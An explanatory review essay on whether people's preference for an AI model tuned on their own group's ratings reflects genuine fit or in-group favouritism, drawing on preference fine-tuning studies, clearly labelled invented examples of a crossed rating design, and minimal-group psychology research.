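# When raters prefer the AI model trained on their own group's feedback: successful alignment or in-group bias

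## The finding and why it can be read in two ways

Developers first train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict how a passage will continue, using very large collections of writing. They then adjust the models so that people find their answers useful and acceptable. Much of this second stage relies on human raters, who score a model's answers or choose the better of two. Raters want different things, so a model adjusted using ratings from one country, political camp or age group will reflect that group's judgements. Two models adjusted using ratings from different groups may therefore turn out rather different.

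Suppose members of each group then try both models and give higher scores to the one trained on their own group's feedback. This is called own-group preference. Two different explanations predict these scores. The training may have worked, so that the model now gives these people answers that suit them. Or the raters may have recognised the model, or thought they did, and scored it more generously because they believed it was their group's.

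### How ratings become a model

The method is generally called preference fine-tuning. It further trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, or on their choices between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In one example, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress and then gives much the same advice. No fact makes either answer the correct one, so the choice depends on what the raters like.

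The best-known early version came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the language model towards high-scoring answers. Many later studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

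Neither version checks the ratings against a standard outside the raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) give the example that if evaluators like short, simple answers to scientific questions, training can push a model towards simple but misleading ones. They argue that evaluators' social, cultural and political backgrounds may significantly influence the model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this influence in their own work. Their labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and even they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. As one way forward, Ouyang and colleagues suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups, or fine-tune to represent them, for use by groups with different values.

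Researchers have since built such models in several ways. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) keeps one base model frozen and trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each culture, so two cultures' models differ only in the adapter. The adapters are trained to imitate example answers, but the same construction also works for learning from comparisons. *CARE* (2025) bases its preference tuning on ratings by native Chinese, Arab and Japanese annotators, who judged nine language models' answers to questions about culture. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) train one model instead of separate ones, and during preference tuning they give it the name of the Reddit community whose preferences it is learning.

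The most direct case comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a common pool, and trained separate models on the feedback of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings, so a difference between the resulting models could not come from one group supplying more data.

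Models trained on different groups' feedback do give different answers, at least when the groups disagree enough. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, tuned one copy of a model on synthetic feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and a second copy on the reverse mixture. They took the groups' preferences from opinion surveys. On 160 unseen questions that divide the parties sharply, the two copies chose different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the base model. Some of these differences could be random variation between training runs, since the study had no pairs trained on identical audiences. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in every run, which chance does not explain well. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, so real audiences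 would probably produce smaller gaps.

### Who judges the result

Often the judges come from the group that supplied the feedback, or are not human. Ouyang and colleagues had their own labelers evaluate the finished model. They also recruited raters who had given none of the training feedback, and these raters preferred the tuned model to GPT-3 at about the same rate. That rules out the possibility that the model had learned only the quirks of 40 individuals. It provides little evidence about group preference, because the comparison was with an untuned model rather than one trained on other people's feedback.

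Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, came closer. They turned survey answers into synthetic preferences and used them to tune models for individual countries. They then showed people in India, Brazil and Japan unlabelled answers from their own country's model and from the untuned original, and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in the country. The evaluators picked the national model with a probability of 0.66 overall (0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan, and a statistically inconclusive 0.58 in Brazil). But a person can find an answer typical without liking it, and the evaluators did not judge other countries' models.

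Other studies address parts of the question. Ali and colleagues trained models on feedback from opposed groups but had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the outputs. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups assess 28 models and found that a model's rank can shift substantially with the age of the people judging it. However, none of the 28 models was built from one group's ratings for comparison with another's. Törnberg and colleagues have paired political models but list a blinded choice experiment between them as future work.

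None of these has a crossed design, in which every group of raters judges every group's model on the same prompts. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that trains a model for each group, has each group rate every model, and separates the two explanations of the result. The logic of such a study is therefore easiest to see with invented numbers.

### An invented example

Groups A and B each supply the feedback for one model. Fresh members of both groups then rate both models on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores, which are made up, are these:

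| | Model A | Model B | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters from group A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Raters from group B | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Let *d* stand for a group's rating of model A minus its rating of model B. For group A, *d* is 4.2 − 3.8 = 0.4. For group B, it is 3.4 − 3.6 = −0.2, and the minus sign means that group B likes its own model better by 0.2. The own-group advantage is the average size of the two preferences:

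own-group advantage = (*d* of group A − *d* of group B) / 2 = (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3

The same four scores can also be used to calculate the general quality difference, which is how much better model A does when both groups count equally. It is half the sum of the two values of *d*, or (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1. The groups also differ in rater severity, the tendency to give low or high scores to everything. Group A gives 4.0 on average and group B gives 3.5, a difference of 0.5. Severity cancels out of the own-group advantage because each *d* is the difference between two scores from the same people.

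Without the second row, a researcher has only group A's scores of 4.2 and 3.8, and might report the 0.4 gap in favour of the home model as own-group preference. But if group B had given 3.9 and 3.5, its *d* would also have been 0.4, so the own-group advantage would be zero and model A would be the better model. If group B had given 3.2 and 3.8, the own-group advantage would be 0.5 and model A would be slightly the worse of the two. Group A's scores are the same in these two cases and the original one, so the researcher can't tell which case applies. The researcher can't determine group A's severity either, since an average of 4.0 could come from generous raters or from two good models.

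Letting each group rate only its own model is no better. The scores are then 4.2 and 3.6, and of the 0.6 difference, 0.5 comes from severity and 0.1 from quality. The own-group advantage cancels out because both scores include it.

A study with machine judges shows how one judge's scores can suggest favouritism that a comparison with other judges doesn't support. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to score conversations with many models, some of them Anthropic's own. On a 5-point scale, the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points above the rest. On the same conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 put Claude models 0.39 points ahead, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro put them 0.35 ahead. After a correction for how each judge used the scale, 0.01 points of bias remained. The judges here are programs, and "group" means only that judge and model share a maker, but the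 same comparison works for human raters. With either kind of judge, though, all three could agree because they share a taste.

Group A's preference for its own model is twice as large as group B's, and even the full table doesn't show why. Model A may be slightly better, with both groups favouring their own model equally, or the models may be equally good, with group A favouring its own more. Both explanations give exactly the same four scores, so the 0.3 is reliable as an average over the two groups but not as an estimate for either one.

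### What the 0.3 could consist of

The crossed design therefore removes severity and general quality and leaves a clean 0.3. It does not explain the 0.3. A rater might give the home model a higher score for reasons of at least three kinds, and as a first approximation they add up:

own-group advantage = substance + group style + belief about the source

Substance is what an answer claims, recommends or takes for granted. If a user asks how to look after an ageing parent, model A might assume that the parent will move in with the family, while model B might begin with care homes, because each learned from what its own raters rewarded. Group style covers tone, length, formality, dialect and familiar references, which can differ between two answers that give the same advice. Belief about the source is whose model the rater thinks it is, and it can raise a score even if the answer's wording stays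 the same.

These parts connect to the two explanations. Fit is the degree to which a model's answers serve the values, needs and knowledge of a group, whoever the rater thinks made the model. In-group favouritism is rating something higher because one believes that it belongs to one's own group, with its content held fixed. Here are two invented ways of dividing the same 0.3:

| | Substance | Group style | Belief about the source | Own-group advantage |
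|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fit | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mostly favouritism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The explanations in both rows would produce exactly the ratings in the table above. Recruiting ten times as many raters would make the 0.3 estimate more precise, but it would not show which explanation is right. To find out, the researcher has to change something else, such as the label showing which group's model wrote each answer, while keeping the answers the same.

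Style is hard to classify. Part of it belongs with fit, because people may follow an explanation more easily in a register they know. But a dialect word or a local reference is also a group cue, a feature that lets a rater guess which group is behind an unlabeled answer, and that belief raises the score a second time. If preference fine-tuning affects style as much as Lambert thinks, this term could be large. The sum is also a simplification because a rater who thinks an answer comes from the other side may read its substance less charitably, in which case the parts interact.

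The finding is hard to interpret partly because of the kind of data used. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the general criticism that preferences mix people's values with other signals, and that a ranking of options doesn't record why someone holds it. An average score of 4.2 doesn't record the raters' reasons either.

### What depends on the answer

The first practical question is whether to build group-specific models at all. Developers already make regional or "sovereign" models for particular languages and communities, and Agarwal and colleagues mention Nanda for Hindi and Jais for Arabic. In the invented example, giving everybody model A would lower group B's ratings by 0.2 points. If that drop reflects the substance of the answers, group B would get worse answers, and a second model is worth building. If it reflects raters' beliefs about whose model they are using, the developer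 could recover the points by changing the name on the screen, and a second model would not improve the answers.

Separate models may also have a downside for everyone else. Törnberg and colleagues simulated users who choose the politically closest model and then supply its feedback, and under some conditions small initial differences between models grew into large ones. Pooling the feedback counteracts this divergence. In a small test with a single run per condition, their paired models disagreed on 31.9% of questions when the feedback streams were fully separate and on 3.8% when both models learned from the whole population. This is a reason to want good evidence that each model fits its group before splitting feedback by group. But pooling isn't neutral either, because, as Törnberg and colleagues note, someone still has to decide whose preferences define the shared target.

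The distinction also affects what a developer can claim. A company might report that conservative users, or users in Japan, rate the model made for them above its rivals, and offer this as evidence that the model is aligned with them. The ratings are strong evidence if the users were responding to the answers, but they could instead result from the company's announcement that the model was theirs.

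One view is that own-group preference is a sign of successful alignment. This fits what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls steerable pluralism, the aim of steering a model to faithfully reflect particular properties or perspectives. The opposing view is that the preference is in-group favouritism, and that raters would rate the same answers lower if they thought another group had shaped them. A third view is that a group's approval cannot by itself show alignment, even when it is free of favouritism. One reason is that the people who trained the model and the people who rate it may share the same mistake. Another is that, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the proper target is a set of standards suited to the system's social role and agreed by everyone with a stake in it.

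## The case that own-group preference shows successful alignment

A developer who builds a model for a particular group hopes that the group will like it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al.) distinguishes three ways to accommodate people whose values differ. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, match the spread of opinion in a population, or take on whichever perspective someone selects. The third is called steerable pluralism, and members of the group are natural judges of whether a model achieves it. If they rated the model built for them no higher than one built for another group, the developer would have reason to think that the steering had failed.

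On this view, own-group preference is the expected sign of success. People see better through glasses made to their own prescription, and preferring those glasses is not considered a bias. The comparison works only if the two models differ in a way that matters to their users, as lenses do. The argument therefore depends on four linked claims: groups judge the same answers differently, training on their feedback carries that difference into the model, the resulting change suits the group, and other members of the group, who gave none of the feedback, prefer the result. If all four hold, own-group preference will appear even when raters don't know which group's feedback trained each model.

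The chain also gives a rough idea of how large the preference should be. Suppose two groups want different answers on 20% of prompts, and training carries half of those differences into their models. The models then differ on 10% of prompts. If raters give the better-suited answer one extra point out of 5 on those prompts, and score the two models equally on the rest, the own-group advantage is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points. The numbers are invented, but they show that a small average advantage is compatible with good fit. If fit explains the advantage, it should come from the prompts on which the groups disagree. Fit would not explain why raters also preferred their own group's model for a task like converting miles into kilometres.

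### Groups judge the same answers differently

Ali and colleagues used a common pool of 1,761 prompts with answers. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and an uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. This gave people plenty to disagree about, and when several people rated the same answer on the same quality, their scores differed about 85% of the time.

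Much of this disagreement is between individuals, so the team used a regression to estimate how each demographic trait affected the ratings with the others held constant. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. A change in odds sounds larger than the matching change in probability. If a White participant had a 50% chance of calling an answer emotionally aware, a similar Black participant would have a chance of about 59%.

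Neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on toxicity ratings, and men and women did not differ significantly on emotional awareness. Raters in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Groups that seem distinct may therefore disagree little on a given task, in which case training a separate model for each would serve no purpose.

These results support the first claim less firmly than they appear to. The groups differ in how high their ratings are, which could reflect how severely each group rates. If Black participants gave every answer a higher score for emotional awareness, they could still rank the answers in the same order as White participants, and both groups would then prefer the same model. A model's fit to a group's views can produce an own-group preference only if the groups disagree about which answers are better. The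 regression doesn't test this, because it estimates one shift for each group across all the answers.

Members of a group also disagree with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. So a conservative who tries a model trained on conservatives' feedback may well disagree with many of the people who gave that feedback. The model can still suit conservatives better on average, but the low agreement limits how much better it can be.

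### Their feedback changes the model

The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Ali and colleagues tuned seven open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's feedback. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers, rating toxicity from 0 to 1 and marking emotional awareness as present or absent. Averaged over the seven models, the versions trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, or about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. The gap between versions trained on White and Black participants' feedback was 0.046. Training on women's feedback gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's.

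All three differences were statistically significant and appeared only in the quality that the team had trained. For example, women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on the model's emotional awareness. This makes it less likely that one group's data simply produced a better model overall. Törnberg and colleagues' experiment with synthetic Democratic and Republican audiences offers similar evidence, because the paired models diverged in the expected political direction.

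The effects are small compared with those of some technical choices. In another of Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on every rater's judgement lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untuned model, while training on the majority vote lowered it by 0.158. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. A developer who combined the ratings differently for two groups could easily mistake the effect of that choice for a difference in the groups' values.

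How harshly each group rates could also matter. In each of the three contrasts, the model trained on the harsher group's feedback scored better. Women saw more toxicity than men, and their model was less toxic. Liberals saw less emotional awareness than conservatives, and White participants saw less than Black participants, but the models trained on liberals' and White participants' feedback showed more of it. Lenient raters may approve borderline answers, which training then treats as examples to follow. In that case, the models would differ because the groups applied different thresholds, even if they agreed about what toxicity and emotional awareness are. The groups may instead value different things. GPT-4o-mini's scores are compatible with both explanations.

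How much a group's feedback reflects its outlook depends partly on the prompts. PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, includes some conversations about values or controversial subjects and others for which participants received no guidance. In *Spica*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) left the unguided conversations out of their test of group alignment because most were simple requests for information that gave groups little to dispute. Ali and colleagues likewise chose prompts about gender. These choices are sensible for detecting an effect, but they make it hard to say what would happen with feedback on everyday use. People from two countries may pick the same recipe or the same explanation of a spreadsheet formula for the same reasons. If the two groups' feedback leads to answers with the same content, a preference for the model trained on one's own group's feedback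 would have to come from its style or from what raters believe about it.

### The change suits the group

Training on a group's feedback can change a model in ways the group doesn't want. Ali and colleagues' scores cannot show whether this happened, because GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of each quality to every group's model. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but they used the same definitions. For example, the model trained on men's feedback scored as more toxic than the one trained on women's. The training worked as intended if the extra "toxic" answers are blunt jokes that men in the study didn't mind, but it went wrong if men would object to them too. Only men's ratings of the model could distinguish these cases, and the team collected none. Some researchers instead compare a tuned model's answers with opinion surveys of the group,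 which shows whether the opinions match but not whether the answers are useful.

*CARE* gives more direct evidence, because it checks models against answers that people from the culture consider right. Two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese rated answers from 1 to 10 for how well they met local expectations. For each question, the training data paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. The trained models then answered 150 new questions about each culture in its own language, and GPT-4o scored their answers against a human reference answer. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with native annotators' ratings, so it was a reasonable substitute for them on this task.

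Training on native ratings generally helped. Google's Gemma2-9B rose from 6.5 to 6.9 on Chinese culture, from 5.3 to 5.8 on Arab culture and from 5.1 to 5.3 on Japanese culture. General preference data didn't reliably help. Training on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness, lowered Gemma2-9B's Chinese score to 6.1. But in Arabic, native ratings had little or no advantage over translated general data. Gemma2-9B scored 5.85 with native ratings and 5.77 with translated data, and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B did equally well with either.

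The better results may not be due to the annotators' membership of the culture, because the subject of the questions changed too. The native speakers rated answers about culture, while the general data covered other subjects. HelpSteer3's Chinese data is neither translated from English nor rated by AI, so its weaker result may have more to do with its subject than with who gave the ratings. *CARE* also varied the subject in a further test, which compared training on questions about the local culture with training on questions about foreign ones and found that a mixture gave the best results on local culture. Isolating the raters' contribution would require having outsiders rate the same answers to the same questions and training a second model on their ratings.

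### What members of a group know

Outsiders can be expected to give worse ratings because group members often know things about their group that others don't. This knowledge affects both the feedback they give and how they judge a finished model. For example, an answer might advise a wedding guest in Japan to give 40,000 yen. A Japanese rater will probably notice the mistake, because the number four is associated with death, but a rater who doesn't know the custom may find the answer clear and helpful. If the Japanese rater prefers a model that avoids this kind of error and the outsider is indifferent, the difference comes from knowledge rather than favouritism.

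In *STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind study that fits this argument, people tried to provoke a language model into breaking rules, including rules against hateful or stereotyped language about particular groups. Annotators who belonged to the group concerned judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for other annotators. This gap is harder to explain by some annotators being stricter in general, because whether an annotator counted as a group member depended on whom the conversation was about.

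The 15-point gap has at least two explanations, however. Members may have recognised insults that outsiders missed, in which case their ratings were more accurate. They may also have seen the same insults as outsiders but applied a stricter standard because the insults were aimed at them. No answer key existed to decide between these explanations, and people can reasonably disagree about how strict the standard should be. The case for in-group knowledge is stronger on questions that have a recognised answer.

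*CARE* included many such questions, and its annotators agreed much more closely than Ali and colleagues' participants did. When additional native speakers rated a sample of the same answers, alpha was between 0.84 and 0.92. The tasks and scales differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people agree more about their culture's customs than about what is toxic. This supports the argument for fit, because a model trained on a few members' knowledge of those customs should also suit members who took no part.

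The researchers also asked native speakers whether they could answer the questions without looking anything up, and ran the same questions through Google. The table shows the share of questions that people could answer and the average score, out of 10, of the best page among the first ten results.

| Subject of the questions | Chinese speakers knew | Best web page | Arabic speakers knew | Best web page | Japanese speakers knew | Best web page |
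|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 96% | 2.7 | 100% | 2.3 | 87% | 2.6 |
| Language, proverbs and slang | 56% | 6.5 | 20% | 7.2 | 23% | 3.0 |

Members knew their culture's social norms very well, but web pages rarely explained them, so native raters can add this kind of knowledge. The reverse was true of Arabic proverbs and slang, where a search often found a good answer that most of the speakers didn't know. Chinese speakers knew just over half of the answers about proverbs and slang, and searches worked far better for these than for social norms. Members of a culture are therefore not authorities on every part of it. If an Arabic speaker approves an answer about etiquette, that is good evidence that the answer is right, but if they approve an explanation of an obscure proverb, it may mean only that the explanation sounded plausible.

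Feedback is also only one way for a model to acquire this knowledge, and often a minor one. Llama 3.1-8B scored 2.6 on Japanese culture. A version with extensive further training on Japanese text scored 5.7, and tuning that version on the native ratings added 0.3. Mistral-7B, which started with little knowledge of Japan, hardly improved when tuned on the ratings. Training on comparisons seems to help a model choose between answers it can already give, but it is poor at supplying missing facts. Larger models may not need the help. GPT-4o scored 8.7 on Chinese social norms and 8.8 on Arab ones without extra tuning, although it was also the judge. If a general model already gets a group's customs right, in-group knowledge gives that group's members little reason to prefer a model trained on their own feedback.

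### Other members prefer the result

Testing the fourth claim requires ratings from group members who gave none of the feedback, and Chen and colleagues collected some. They recruited four groups of Americans, dividing Democrats and Republicans into those who regularly took part in religious activities and those who didn't. In the first stage, 544 people rated possible answers to difficult prompts from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). Each prompt had five answers, written using different strategies so that a group whose views existing models rarely express would still have something to choose.

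Their system doesn't retrain the model. When a new prompt arrives, it retrieves similar prompts that the group has already rated and shows them to the model as examples. The usual method picks examples by similarity alone, which can bring up cases that the group doesn't care about or can't agree on. Spica adds two measures. Stability is high when members give the same answer similar ratings, and the formula is the variance between members, averaged over the answers, with a minus sign. Contrast is high when a member rates some answers much better than others, and it is the variance across the answers, averaged over members. Two invented raters scoring five answers show why both are useful:

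| First rater | Second rater | Stability | Contrast | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | A strong preference that they share |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | Neither rater minds |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −2 | 2 | Strong preferences that conflict |

Only the first row is a good guide to what the group wants. Spica combines both measures with similarity. For each group, it chooses the weights that make the retrieved examples best predict that group's ratings of new prompts.

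Another 240 people compared ways of presenting the examples to the model, seeing the competing systems only as "System A" to "System E". The best method for GPT-4o was to show the model an answer the group liked next to one the group disliked. No method gave a reliable improvement with the much smaller Llama 3-8B.

For the final test, Chen and colleagues recruited 120 new people from the same four groups to rate answers to 75 new prompts. Each system was labeled with a codename. A third of the raters saw answers based on everyone's pooled preferences, leaving about 80 to rate the group-specific answers, or 20 per group if the groups were equal in size. The next table shows how far above or below the ordinary GPT-4o each group rated its own steered version, on the 5-point scale.

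| Group | Examples chosen by similarity | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

Both columns use examples drawn from the group's own ratings, but both Republican groups gave the similarity-based version lower average scores than a model not steered towards them. Using a group's feedback evidently doesn't guarantee its approval, so a developer can learn something from that approval. With Spica, all four groups gave their steered version a higher average score than the ordinary one. We would expect this if the steered versions fit their groups, and it happened among new raters whose form identified each system only by a codename.

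The statistical support is thin, though. Scores rose by 0.16 points from the first column to the second for both Republican groups, with a p-value of 0.044 for the non-religious group and 0.051 for the religious one. Over all four groups, no method was significantly better than another. If Spica had no effect at all, four independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time, and Chen and colleagues also made other comparisons. The two columns also differ in more than the choice of examples, because only Spica gave the model examples of disliked answers as well as liked ones. Non-religious Democrats gave Spica a lower score than the simpler method.

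A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues report no ratings by one group of the answers made for another. Each group compared its own steered version with the ordinary model and with other ways of steering towards the same group. If the examples made GPT-4o's answers a little clearer for everybody, the own-group advantage could be zero even though every number in the Spica column is positive. Agarwal and colleagues compared national models with an untuned one, so their results could also reflect a general improvement.

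The fourth claim is therefore the least well supported. The experiments give reasonable evidence that feedback from different groups can produce different models, and that native speakers' feedback can improve a model's grasp of their culture. They don't show that people prefer the model steered towards their own group to one steered towards another. Chen and colleagues had already steered the same model towards four groups, so they could have tested this by showing each group the answers made for the other three.

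## The case that own-group preference is in-group favouritism

People often favour their own group even when the options are otherwise identical. If a group's name alone can raise a score, raters could show an own-group preference even between two copies of the same model.

Most of the evidence comes from people judging other people. In laboratory experiments, people favour their own group even when its members have no history or interests in common. Supervisors, sports judges and song-contest voters assess real performances, and researchers who study them have had to separate favouritism from honest differences of opinion.

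### Groups with nothing behind them

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) looked for discrimination that neither self-interest nor existing hostility could explain. According to *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots appeared on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each participant privately that their answers placed them in a group, such as the "overestimators" or the "Klee group". The assignment was actually random.

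Each participant next divided money between pairs of other people, and could never award any to themselves. They knew each recipient only by a code number and a group. The booklets offered a fixed set of splits, which set different motives against one another. The numbers below illustrate one such choice:

| Member of own group gets | Member of other group gets | Own group's lead | Total paid out |
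|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

Someone who wants the most for their own group, or the largest total payout from the experimenters, should choose the bottom row. A fair-minded person might choose the middle row. The top row makes sense only for someone who cares about beating the other group, because it gives their own member 12 fewer points than the bottom row.

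Participants favoured their own group. Tajfel and colleagues found that the clearest influence on their choices was the wish to maximise the difference between the groups, even when this meant giving up other advantages. Tajfel and Turner (1979) point out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that fairness also mattered, so the typical participant did not always choose the option that most favoured their own group.

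Billig and Tajfel found in 1973 that the favouritism remained even when they told participants that the groups were random. They were testing whether it came from assumed similarity, since a boy who thinks he is in the Klee group may expect its other members to share his taste, and people tend to like those who resemble them. According to Tajfel and Turner, random membership of a group even had a stronger effect than similarity between individuals who had not been divided into groups.

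Another objection is that participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted. If a researcher divides people into groups and then mentions the groups on every page, discrimination may look like the expected response. Tajfel and Turner reply that only a tiny minority of participants had some idea of the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and that even they did not always act on it. They add that we would still need to explain why a mere hint produces competition so much more easily than cooperation. For AI raters, the objection counts against the fit reading whichever side is right, because a rater who scores "their" model higher to please the researcher is not responding to the quality of its answers either.

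### How large the effect is

The favouritism is reliable but not large. Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) cite a 1992 meta-analysis by Mullen, Brown and Smith that found a moderate in-group preference. A later meta-analysis, *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), found a small to medium effect. It covered decisions about whether to give something up to help someone, and was not limited to minimal groups. By the usual convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations and a medium one about 0.5.

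An effect of that size could account for a large own-group advantage in ratings of AI models. If scores on a 5-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, favouritism of 0.3 standard deviations on both sides would produce the entire 0.3-point advantage in the invented example. Dividing money is not the same as scoring an answer, so this shows only that favouritism could be large enough to explain the advantage.

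The effect also depends on the circumstances. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed 84 published experiments in which people allocated money, points or other rewards. They scored each experiment 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether a given factor had clearly increased discrimination, then averaged the scores rather than pooling effect sizes. The evidence was strongest for making people more conscious of their group and reminding them of norms such as loyalty or competition. Reminding people of equality reduced discrimination. Some recent work also suggests that some people don't discriminate at all, even when the average shows discrimination.

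A study of AI models could therefore create some of the favouritism it measures, because asking people about their politics and then telling them that they will compare a "liberal" and a "conservative" model makes the groups hard to ignore. Real political or national groups also matter far more to their members than a supposed talent for counting dots, and in some of the experiments that Pechar and Kranton reviewed, discrimination increased when people had chosen their group or found it more meaningful. This suggests that the minimal experiments could understate favouritism between real groups. It is less certain that bias in minimal groups and bias in real groups are closely related. *PSA008*, a planned multi-country study by the Psychological Science Accelerator, was designed to compare the minimal effect with favouritism towards relatives and compatriots.

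Most participants in the older experiments were White, middle-class Western students. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that a 20-country study from 2025 found in-group favouritism in every country, although its size varied. In an earlier comparison, Americans showed more favouritism than Japanese participants did. So even if favouritism explained all of an own-group advantage, the advantage could still vary in size between countries.

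Not every group favours itself. Tajfel and Turner describe a good deal of older research in which members of subordinate groups rated the dominant group more highly than their own, a pattern they thought was already changing by the 1970s. If members of a low-status group today expected a high-status group's model to be better, that expectation would weaken their preference for their own group's model and could hide a real difference in how well the two models fit them.

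Favouritism may also depend on the type of question. Buhl (1999) combined 52 results from minimal group experiments and found more favouritism when people rated good qualities or gave rewards than when they rated bad qualities or gave penalties. If the same holds for AI models, the own-group advantage should be larger for helpfulness than for toxicity. If the advantage comes from fit instead, it should depend on what the groups disagree about, so there is no general reason to expect this difference.

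### When the recipient is a machine

People might not extend group loyalty to a computer program. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, tested an effect closely related to the minimal group effect on 500 people in the United States. Participants saw a cloud of dots for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it contained more or fewer than a stated number. They then chose how many points to give another agent if it had given the same answer, and how many if it had given the opposite answer. About half believed the agent was a person and half believed it was an AI. In reality there was no agent, and the number of dots always equalled the stated number, so neither answer was better.

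The team measured discrimination on three scales from −12 to 12, where 0 means equal treatment and positive scores mean favouring an agent that agreed with the participant. In the AI condition the averages were 3.46, 1.26 and 3.04, or about 0.65, 0.35 and 0.55 standard deviations, so people moderately favoured an AI that agreed with them. They favoured a human who agreed with them by almost the same amount. The estimated difference between the AI and human conditions was 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.6.

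The researchers had expected more discrimination against the AI because people often distrust algorithms, but neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it predicted how people allocated the points. The experiment was highly artificial, and participants never learned what an AI would do with money. It also didn't assign anyone to a group. Agreement was the only thing participants could have in common with the agent, so the result shows that people reward a machine for agreeing with them, which is not quite the same as rewarding it for belonging to their group.

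Experiments with robots have tested the effect of group membership. In *When a Robot's Group Membership Matters*, Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) assigned a humanoid robot called NAO to either a participant's own minimal group or the other group. The 45 participants evaluated the robot more positively when it belonged to their group. In Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt's *Social categorization of social robots* (2012), people rated a robot more favourably when its name and place of production suggested their own nation. This is closer to a company announcing that it has built a model for a particular country. None of these experiments asked people to judge anything a machine had written, so they don't show how much favouritism would remain once raters had answers to read.

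### Supervisors rating workers

One experiment described by Tajfel and Turner did give people work to judge. Turner had 144 male students discuss an issue in groups of three, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rate their own group's work and another group's. Arts students, who believed verbal intelligence mattered for them, showed more bias than science students, who did not believe this. Having something real to evaluate didn't remove the bias, but these students were judging work they had done themselves, and people may overrate their own work for reasons unrelated to groups.

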